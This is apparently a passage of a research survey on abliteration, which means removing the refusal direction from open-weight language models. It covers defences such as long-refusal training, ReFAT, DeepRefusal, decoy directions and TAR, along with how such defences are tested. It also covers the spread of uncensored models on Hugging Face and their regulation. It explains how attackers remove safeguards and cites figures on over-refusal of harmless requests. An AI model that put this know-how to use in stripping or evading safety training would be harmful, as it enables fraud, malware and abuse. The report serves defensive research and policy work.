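Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because refusals are short and formulaic, which could concentrate the refusal signal in one direction of the model's activations. They tried to spread the signal over many dimensions by fine-tuning three small models on 4,289 harmful requests with long refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, each consisting of a neutral introduction to the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation.

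The team then abliterated the original and the fine-tuned models. For each model, they chose the direction whose removal stopped the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent. They tested the abliterated models on 550 harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Refusals, original model, before and after the edit | Refusals, trained on long refusals, before and after the edit | MMLU, trained on long refusals, before and after the edit |
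|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0%, 20.7% | 100.0%, 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1%, 15.1% | 100.0%, 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8%, 13.6% | 100.0%, 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

After editing, refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 points in the models trained on long refusals, compared with 78 to 80 points in the originals. Two of the trained models also lost about five points on MMLU, more than the originals did. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with general ability, so that an attacker can't remove refusals without making the model less capable.

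The reported refusal rates may be slightly inflated, because the judge decided whether each answer was safe, and an incoherent answer can be judged safe. About 11% of the edited Llama model's answers were incoherent.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with models trained on the same number of short refusals, so some of the benefit could come from extra refusal training of any kind. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary refusal training on Llama 2 7B and found that it lowered the success rate of deleting the refusal direction only from 90.4% to 73.3%. The length or variety of the refusals therefore probably matters, although the two papers used different data and tests.

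Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why variety might help. If every refusal in the training data begins in the same way, every example pushes the model's activations in much the same direction. One way to measure this is the stable rank of a matrix $A$ whose columns are the changes produced by different examples:

$$\text{stable rank}(A) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

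The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how large the changes are along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is 1 if all the changes point the same way and 4 if they are spread equally over four directions. In a case study of a single small model, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Labunets found that more varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusals harder to remove by deleting a direction.

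### Refusing without the refusal direction

Another approach is to carry out the attack during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. For a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $y$, the training program minimises

$$-p\,\ln \Pr(y \mid x,\ \text{direction deleted}) \;-\; (1-p)\,\ln \Pr(y \mid x)$$

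where $p$ is the probability of deleting the refusal direction from the model's activations. The first term becomes small only if the model can refuse by some other means. Training changes the activations, so the program recalculates the direction every four steps. It also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers to keep the model useful.

Yu and colleagues tested three models on 400 harmful requests while deleting the refusal direction from the models' activations. Training that included this deletion lowered the attack's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4% for Llama 3 8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma 7B. Training on the same data without the deletion lowered it only to 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, respectively. MMLU scores changed by less than a point.

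ReFAT also helped against prompt-based attacks. For Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of GCG from 27.1% to 13.3% and that of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, from 29.9% to 11.5%.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues reran successful prompts from four jailbreak methods, but reset the activations along the refusal direction to their usual level for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working. The 2024 study of an adversarial suffix had not run this experiment, which gives much stronger evidence than the earlier correlation did that prompt jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction. It also explains how training against a weight edit could protect against prompts.

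Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, makes the simulated attack less predictable by deleting the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also starts some of the model's replies with harmful text, so that the model learns to refuse partway through an answer. Training took about 45 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

The results varied greatly between models. Before the training, deleting the refusal direction succeeded on 92.5% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and 78.9% to Gemma 7B. Afterward, it succeeded on 0.2% for Llama 3 and none for Gemma. For Llama 2 7B, the success rate fell from 90.4% to 36.9%. The training also made Llama 3 less useful, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94. The trained model refused 28.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 20.0% for a version trained the same way without the deletions.

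The two papers report conflicting results on whether to recalculate the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues calculated it once, before training. When they recalculated it during training, deleting the direction from the finished Llama 3 model succeeded 75.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues also recalculated it and reported that their method worked. The training data and procedures differ in other ways, so it isn't clear why the results differ.

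Two 2026 papers develop the idea further. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* proposes simulating abliteration in whichever layer it does the most harm. In one experiment, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, so the model still answered about half of the harmful requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a repeated version, in which researchers find a direction whose removal disables refusal, train the model to refuse without it, then look for the next one while keeping all the earlier ones deleted. If this works as intended, refusal no longer depends on any single direction.

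### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* leaves the model's refusal mechanism in place and interferes with the attacker's measurement of it. The defence adds a large decoy signal that appears mainly on harmful requests and is at a right angle to the refusal direction. Attackers estimate the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, so their estimate then mostly reflects the decoy.

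In the earlier three-entry example, the difference between the averages was $(3, 0, 4)$, with length 5. If a decoy adds 20 to the second entry on harmful requests, the difference becomes $(3, 20, 4)$, with length 20.6. The attacker's estimate then has a cosine similarity of $5/20.6 \approx 0.24$ with the true direction. Deleting the estimated direction from a pure refusal signal of $(3, 0, 4)$ leaves 4.7 of its original 5 along the true direction. A real network is more complicated, because decoys and refusal signals pass through many layers together.

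The method produces the decoy by rewriting a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. These neurons compute an activation $x$'s component along the refusal direction, $a = \hat r^{\top}x$, and add a multiple of the decoy direction that grows roughly as $a^2$ when $a$ is large and positive. Harmful requests therefore trigger a much larger decoy than harmless ones. An optimiser chooses the decoy directions so that a simulated attack changes the model's output as little as possible. On Llama 3 8B, optimised decoys lowered the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%, whereas random ones lowered it only to 72.3%.

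The decoys lowered Heretic's success rate on the same model from 88.7% to 18%. One run of the defence takes about two minutes on a data-centre GPU and leaves the rest of the weights unchanged. The decoys also lowered GCG's success rate from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR still succeeded 37.5% of the time.

In the test, the attacker has only the protected model and doesn't fine-tune it. A developer can meet the first condition by adding the decoys before release. If a hosting site adds them to its copy of Llama 3, anyone can still get the unprotected original elsewhere.

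### Training against later fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect models against attackers who train them further. Their method, called TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step, the program simulates several attackers by fine-tuning the current model for a few steps, and checks how well the safeguard has survived. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would do less damage. Writing $a(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack $a$, the aim is

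$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

The first loss is high when attacks succeed, and the second is high when the model gets worse at ordinary text. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run would take a great deal of computation, so the program treats the attack as a fixed shift, $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$, calculates which way to move the attacked weights, and moves the original weights the same way.

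Tamirisa and colleagues applied this to refusals and to hazardous knowledge, where the safeguard makes the model answer questions badly. For knowledge, they first tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. The error rose sharply for the first few steps, but then the simulated attacker recovered. Training the attacked model to be maximally uncertain about the next token worked better and eventually held the attacker back for the whole run.

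The TAR team tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks with different data, learning rates, optimisers and batch sizes, including some that had broken earlier versions. On multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability. The team reports that it withstood attacks of hundreds of steps. Because the questions test knowledge, the results are weaker evidence of whether a model will keep refusing.

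### How much the results depend on the test

*Decoy Direction Optimization* directly compares several defences on Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful output, and RepBend trains the model to separate its activations for safe and unsafe text. The table's second and third columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered when it had not been attacked.

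| Defence | Direction deleted from activations | Heretic, best of 200 trials | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

ReFAT looks excellent in the first test but almost useless in the second. All four defences also weakened under an attack that adapted to the protected model, with worst-case attack success rates ranging from 58% against RepBend to 75% against circuit breakers. The rate against the decoy defence was 65%, but that test used a version with more varied decoys than the one in the table.

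These figures come from the developers of one of the competing defences, and Young's repeated runs showed how much the results of a Heretic search can vary by chance. The ReFAT model tested here may also differ from the original. It answered 60.4% of harmless requests, while Yu and colleagues reported that theirs answered 97.6% of requests of the same kind. Even so, a gap of 81 points between two tests of the same model is too large to be due to chance.

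A 2024 study by Qi, Wei and colleagues, cited by Young, found that a defence that appears to work can fail after small changes to the attack. Later papers, including *Fool's Gold* (2026), report that some published defences failed when researchers changed the weights in other ways.

Narrow testing makes such reversals likely. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes another defence against abliteration, finds that earlier evaluations tested each defence against at most one abliteration attack. It also reports that, on Llama 3.2 1B, 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data brought every defended model within 0.07 of the undefended one on a measure of harm. The paper leaves fine-tuning out of its main evaluation because this attack no longer distinguishes one defence from another.

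A defence that stops only abliteration is seriously limited, because fine-tuning costs so little. It might still discourage people who rely on automatic tools, but a single person with some experience training models can publish a version without refusals.

A convincing test would first state what the attacker has, including computing power, data and any unprotected version of the model. If a developer also releases the base model, an attacker can train it on instruction data with the refusals removed, as Hartford did in 2023, without using the protected version.

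The testers should then work out each attack afresh on the protected model, as *Fool's Gold* recommends, rather than reuse a direction or setting found on the original model. They should try several kinds of edit as well as fine-tuning, repeat the runs that involve chance, and report the worst result along with the average. A control model with the same amount of ordinary refusal training would also help.

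A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a defence works, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense would also have one. The test should also measure how useful the model is for harmless work before the attack and how good its harmful answers are afterwards. Ideally, researchers who didn't develop the defence should choose the attacks, and the test should use requests that played no part in the defence's design.

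### Removing the knowledge instead

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data means that someone can remove every refusal and still get little help from the model on the filtered subjects, because it never learned the material. In the earlier formula $S = (1-R)\,q$, where $R$ is the share of tasks a model refuses and $q$ is its score on the ones it attempts, filtering is meant to limit $q$ on those subjects, while most of the defences above are meant to keep $R$ high.

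*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of this approach. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. The filtering had no measurable effect on unrelated abilities.

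The resistance makes sense, since the attacker has to teach the model a subject instead of reactivating knowledge it already has. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, such as in web search results. An attacker who can find the right documents may therefore need the model only to understand and combine them. OpenAI allowed for this in its tests of gpt-oss by giving the altered model a web browser.

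Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge of pathogens is specialised enough to leave out of the training data, but a model needs only ordinary language skills to write a threat or a fraudulent email. A developer also has to filter before the most expensive stage of training, so the method can't protect a base model that already exists.

According to Young, the defence in *Fool's Gold* trains the model to answer most hazardous requests with false information, on the assumption that attackers will remove its refusals. If a test only counted refusals, the model would look completely unprotected, so a fair test has to check whether its answers are correct. The risk is that people with a legitimate reason to ask would also get false answers.

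### Defences in released models

Among widely used open-weight models, gpt-oss is a documented case of filtering, but OpenAI didn't claim that its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

Most public examples of the other defences are research versions of existing models. Tamirisa and colleagues released their models, and *Decoy Direction Optimization* used downloadable versions of Llama 3 8B with trained defences in its comparison. Meta's own release of Llama 3 8B showed little resistance in the same tests.

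Readers often can't tell from developers' documents whether a model has such protection. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), which provides software for testing models with their safeguards removed, found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were running comprehensive tests of this kind. The paper came out a month before OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss.

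## How uncensored models are copied, used and regulated

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Most people who want to run one of these models need a compressed copy that fits on their own computer. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model.

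### How one upload becomes many copies

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who remove refusals from models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who compress and repackage the results. Only 24% of the producers also redistribute. Most producers (61%) published only one model, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher with 2,905, Triangle104 with 936 and RichardErkhov with 364. The owner of the RichardErkhov account says he belongs to "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may be only two independent operations.

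Producers don't have to request these copies. The mradermacher account takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far, and partly automates its compression. Because it responds to what users want to run, copies are spread unevenly, and the average of 2.4 per original is misleading. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by one producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine each. The remaining originals average about 1.9, and many may have none.

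Each compressed copy is a complete model in its own file, under someone else's account, and it runs without the original. If Hugging Face or the producer deletes the original, the copies remain.

Triangle104 redistributed compressed copies of other accounts' models. Its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, and 10a Labs gives no reason. Other redistributors had often compressed the same models. For instance, the accounts mradermacher and bartowski had also made copies of the Dolphin model that Venice.ai commissioned. 10a Labs reports that Triangle104's 936 files persist as further copies, but doesn't say how many of them are still available.

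Copies also spread to other sites. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other platforms for the models they had identified on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 of them (33%), mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope. Many smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to make their collections more attractive, so an uncensored model can end up on several sites without anyone trying to preserve it.

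Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised on the chat platform Discord, downloaded the models before the ban took effect and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Even if every copy of an uncensored model were deleted, somebody could make a new one within a couple of hours by running Heretic on the developer's own release, as long as that release was still available.

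### Three counts of uncensored models

Two other groups have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face and, unlike 10a Labs, also tested some of them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files), and Lin and colleagues found 11,598.

| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | March 2026 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
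| Repositories | 12,360 | 8,608 | 11,598 |
| Compressed or repackaged copies | 66% | at least 54% | 75% |
| Uncensored models tested | none | 20 | 84 |
| Harmful requests they answered | – | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Harmful requests ordinary models answered | – | 19.2% | 23.1% |

The totals differ mainly because the three studies define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues include any model without proper safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them, so their list contains base models that nobody had trained to refuse, such as Mistral 7B and GPT-Neo. The eight most downloaded models on the list are all base models or ordinary chat models, and they account for about 44% of its downloads.

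Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", but also "roleplay" and "unlock", so a model for playing fictional characters could be counted even if its maker hadn't altered its refusals. 10a Labs had the strictest definition. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read each search result and kept only those connected with deliberately removing safety training, which excluded 30%. Its 12,360 repositories include 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

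All three count repositories, so one model in five compressed formats can appear five times. Without the compressed copies, the list by Lin and colleagues shrinks to 2,951 models, fairly close to the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs study. That agreement is partly coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and only one includes unmodified base models.

The compliance tests also used different methods. Sokhansanj wrote 50 requests with the help of another model, had GPT-5 judge the answers, and counted partial compliance. He chose the 20 models partly for their size and recency. Lin and colleagues took 55 requests from an existing collection, tested a random sample of models along with the models they were derived from, and searched the answers for 227 stock refusal phrases. Matching phrases can misclassify a warning as a refusal, as Young found with Heretic, which may partly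 explain Lin and colleagues' lower figure. The 74.1% that 10a Labs cites for Sokhansanj's study comes from an earlier preprint. The table gives the figures from the original article, for which Sokhansanj published a two-page correction in January 2026.

Both studies found that uncensored models answer three to four times as many harmful requests as ordinary models do, but still refuse a fifth to a third of them. Lin and colleagues also compared small samples of modified models with the models they were made from. Abliterated models answered 68.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 12.5% for their originals. Fine-tuned models answered 77.6%, up from 20.6%. Compressed copies of uncensored models answered 68.1%, compared with 71.9% for the uncompressed versions, so compression brings back few of the refusals.

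### What people build with them

A few models power a large share of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found. The Dolphin family, which Hartford started, accounts for 499 of them, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a free program for running models at home. Ollama's own library includes Dolphin, so developers can install it with one command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%.

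General chatbots make up 37% of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16% each. Another 92 applications offer sexual role-play or stories, and nine generate malware. One GitHub user built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on an older Dolphin model that other developers use for ordinary chat. The malicious functions came from the prompts, the tools connected to the model and the interface design.

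10a Labs used a single AI model to class 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Nobody checked a sample by hand or measured how often the model was wrong. The definition of malicious is also broad, covering hacking, fraud and malware but also any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include erotic fiction.

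Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure from a manual review. Two security professionals examined GitHub projects, identified 229 applications that used uncensored models, and judged 14 of them (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The reviewers thought most of the others had benign purposes.

A moderately careless classifier could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 6% is also right for the larger collection, so that about 100 of the 1,643 applications are malicious. A classifier that caught all 100 but also flagged one in five of the rest would report

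$$100 + 0.2 \times 1{,}543 \approx 409$$

which is almost the same as 411. GPT-5 may have been far more accurate than that. In Sokhansanj's study it agreed with a human reader on 99.7% of 300 answers about whether a model had complied. But an application's purpose is harder to judge than a model's answer, and the two studies collected different applications and defined malice differently.

Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that sell access to uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and ran two Dolphin models under new names. It had rules against role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, but Lin and colleagues found users who wrote prompts to evade those rules.

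There is less evidence of organised crime. Lin and colleagues identified 32 listings that involved uncensored models among 16,106 collected from three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the rest experienced users told others how to build their own. *Malla*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, estimated that a criminal service called WormGPT had earned more than $28,000 in two months. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and other customers had the same complaint, which gave buyers a reason to want advice on building their own.

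A forum listing shows that somebody is selling or recommending a model, but not what buyers do with it. People who run a model at home leave even less evidence. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models without the monitoring that hosted services apply. The count includes computers running ordinary models as well as uncensored ones, and it excludes computers that aren't exposed to the internet.

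Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a US-funded counterterrorism research consortium, worries more about the encouragement abliterated models give than the information they provide. He said in an NPR story that some of them respond to a request about a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further. This side effect is plausible because removing refusals leaves the model's training to be helpful in place, but his account is anecdotal.

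### Lawful reasons to want one

Fiction is probably the most common lawful use. Lin and colleagues sorted the models they studied by the purposes developers gave in tags and descriptions. They found 3,446 for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. They class all three as malicious functions, but sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries, and a tag doesn't show what anybody wrote with the model.

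Security work is a less common use, but the evidence for it is better. Carleo and colleagues had to abliterate their most capable model before it would write the flawed code they needed. The benefit depends on the task, since removing the refusal direction hardly helped with the defensive work that David and Gervais tested. In the NPR story, Noam Schwartz of Alice said that models without guardrails can help catch criminals, and Hunter suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

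Researchers who study refusals need models that don't refuse. Zhan and colleagues used an uncensored Llama 2 to write the training examples for their GPT-4 experiment. To let others check the results of the 2026 study, Young released all the edited models selected in it except five versions of Gemma 2 27B.

Models also refuse some requests by mistake. In the tests of decoy directions described earlier, the unprotected Llama 3 8B declined about 5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Some mistaken refusals involve political speech. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, relaying a July 2026 Associated Press story, describes a study that found AI models applying restrictive governments' limits on speech in countries where they don't apply. For example, a protester in Brisbane might not get help with materials criticising China or Saudi Arabia.

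One reader of that story asked why anyone would bother with such chatbots when uncensored open models are free. An uncensored model would help if the original refused the request, but much less if the original had learned a one-sided account of events (one possible cause suggested in the study), because removing refusals doesn't correct what a model learned from its training data.

What counts as unsafe or unlawful also varies by country. Some of the 50 requests in Sokhansanj's test were based on Chinese rules about social stability and national security, so an answer that he counted as compliance with an unsafe request could be legal elsewhere.

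### What Hugging Face and model licences forbid

Before uploading a model to Hugging Face, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that somebody could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The rule doesn't mention refusals, but it could apply to many uncensored models. It appears in the version in force in August 2026, as quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks the site's terms.

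The maker of an ordinary abliterated chat model probably couldn't satisfy a strict reading of this rule. Abliteration removes refusals of every kind, and Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models answered 66% of requests about child abuse without refusing, compared with 21% for ordinary models. In practice, Hugging Face tolerates abliterated models and listed more than 6,000 of them in May 2026.

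The policy gives Hugging Face broad discretion. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other content as machine learning advances, with consent as a "core value" (quoted by ConductAtlas). The company's measures listed by ConductAtlas include "unranking", which makes content less prominent without removing it. The policy is dated April 10, 2025, so Hugging Face doesn't seem to have rewritten it in response to Heretic.

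Lin and colleagues say enforcement depends on people reporting content, and they criticise Hugging Face for not looking for uncensored models itself. Only 1,916 of the models on their list, or 16.5%, had a label warning that they were not for all audiences.

Developers of the original models also set rules through their licences. Google's use policy for Gemma forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters. Whether this covers abliteration is debatable, because a filter can mean a separate program that screens text, whereas abliteration changes how the model itself responds. If it does, the Gemma-derived repositories in the 10a Labs study, roughly a tenth of the total, may be in breach. To enforce the policy, Google would have to identify the people responsible, many of whom use pseudonyms, and decide that they were worth pursuing.

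The licence breaches that researchers have documented involve commercial use. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 98 uncensored models behind commercial websites had licences that restrict commercial use, and almost half of the 52 websites used at least one of these models. A developer could stop such a website for breaching the licence without showing that anyone had used it for harm, but the same licence would allow a hobbyist to run the model at home.

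### When European law treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, among other duties. A person who removes a model's refusals would have such duties only if the law treated them as the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when that happens.

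The general test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission judges this case by case but will generally presume a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

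$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

$C$ is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

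Abliteration comes nowhere near even the lower threshold. Young's longest Heretic search in 2025 took 109 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. Such a GPU performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at most, so the search used no more than

$$109 \times 60 \times 10^{15} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. Fine-tuning doesn't reach it either. Hartford trained his 7-billion-parameter WizardLM for 26 hours on four older GPUs, which comes to about $10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 1/300 of the threshold.

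The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as modifications above the one-third threshold. On this narrow reading of the general test, a person who uploads an abliterated model is not its provider. But the test's wording leaves some room for a regulator to argue that removing every refusal significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes.

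The Commission's choice of computing as the measure makes sense for capabilities. Making a model much more capable usually takes a lot of training, and the rule spares thousands of small developers who adapt models to a language or a trade. But computing is a poor measure of how readily a model complies with harmful requests, because a small edit can change that almost completely.

Treating these people as providers might achieve little. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier's duties normally cover only the modification, including any additional training data. Somebody who abliterated a model would therefore have a short document to write and almost no data to describe. But somebody who modified a model with systemic risk would have to meet all the obligations for such models and notify the Commission, so a rule based on risk would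 matter most for the largest open models.

### Whether to act against redistributors

10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply of uncensored models. The 22 most active producers made 31% of the originals, whereas three redistributors made 52% of the compressed copies. A platform that removed or unranked a few redistributors' accounts would affect more of the supply than one that pursued the same number of producers.

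Convenience seems to matter to users. Developers published about 30 new applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. According to 10a Labs, growth picked up in mid-2025, when Ollama's library was maturing, some months before Heretic increased the supply of models. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that difficult installation had been holding developers back. If so, making installation harder could reduce use, at least among people who aren't very determined.

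The same evidence suggests that redistributors may not be the best target. Ollama's library appears in three times as many applications as direct downloads from Hugging Face, and a single company controls Dolphin's one entry there. Removing that entry would inconvenience more developers, including those whose applications are harmless, than removing many Hugging Face accounts would.

A few accounts dominate compression because they have automated it. The work doesn't require rare skill, the software is free, and Hugging Face itself offers a tool for it, so others could replace a removed account fairly quickly. Removing an account can also take down many models that aren't uncensored. RichardErkhov, for example, has compressed more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them are uncensored.

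The number of copies doesn't show how much they are used, and the download figures are hard to reconcile. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models account for only 10.1% of the downloads he could track, which would make redistributors fairly unimportant. But he also reports that mradermacher, an account known mainly for compressed copies, had 21.5% of all downloads. The 10.1% figure is probably an underestimate, because his method treated models without a compression label as uncompressed. His figures do show that downloads are concentrated, with five accounts responsible for 60.6% of them.

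A platform could find uncensored models by searching for words associated with uncensoring, as Triangle104 did when choosing what to compress, but uploaders could then stop using those words. Lin and colleagues built a more robust classifier that also considers which models and datasets a model derives from. It classified about 98.9% of models correctly, compared with 74.2% for keyword searches, on a test set in which half of the models were uncensored.

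Uncensored models are rare on Hugging Face as a whole, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of the site's 2 million models are uncensored and that the classifier wrongly flags 1.15% of the others. It would flag about 9,900 uncensored models and 22,900 ordinary ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be false. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the classifier only to about 17,000 models that already looked relevant. A platform could do the same and, if it had the staff, check the results by hand.

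A platform could also test the models directly, though the main example so far concerns images. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine image-editing models on Hugging Face with a plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. In August the organisation built a prototype that automatically checks applications on the site for this ability. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports that the findings prompted regulatory scrutiny in the EU and the UK.

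A similar test for language models would be easy to build, since it could send a few dozen harmful requests and count the refusals. The result would be harder to act on, because an app that undresses people in photographs has few lawful uses, while a model that never refuses could be used by a novelist, a security researcher or a fraudster.

In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models that NCITE organised. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". But as NPR points out, people get it from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public sites run by known companies. A law aimed at those companies could be enforced, unlike one aimed at anonymous hobbyists, but it would also affect everyone who uses the sites lawfully.

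According to NPR, Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if platforms remove abliterated models. He fears that restrictions would leave unrestricted AI in the hands of the powerful and "lock in power structures forever". That argument is stronger against a ban on possessing uncensored models than against a hosting site's decision not to distribute them, because anyone still able to download the original and edit it could make an unrestricted model, though less conveniently.
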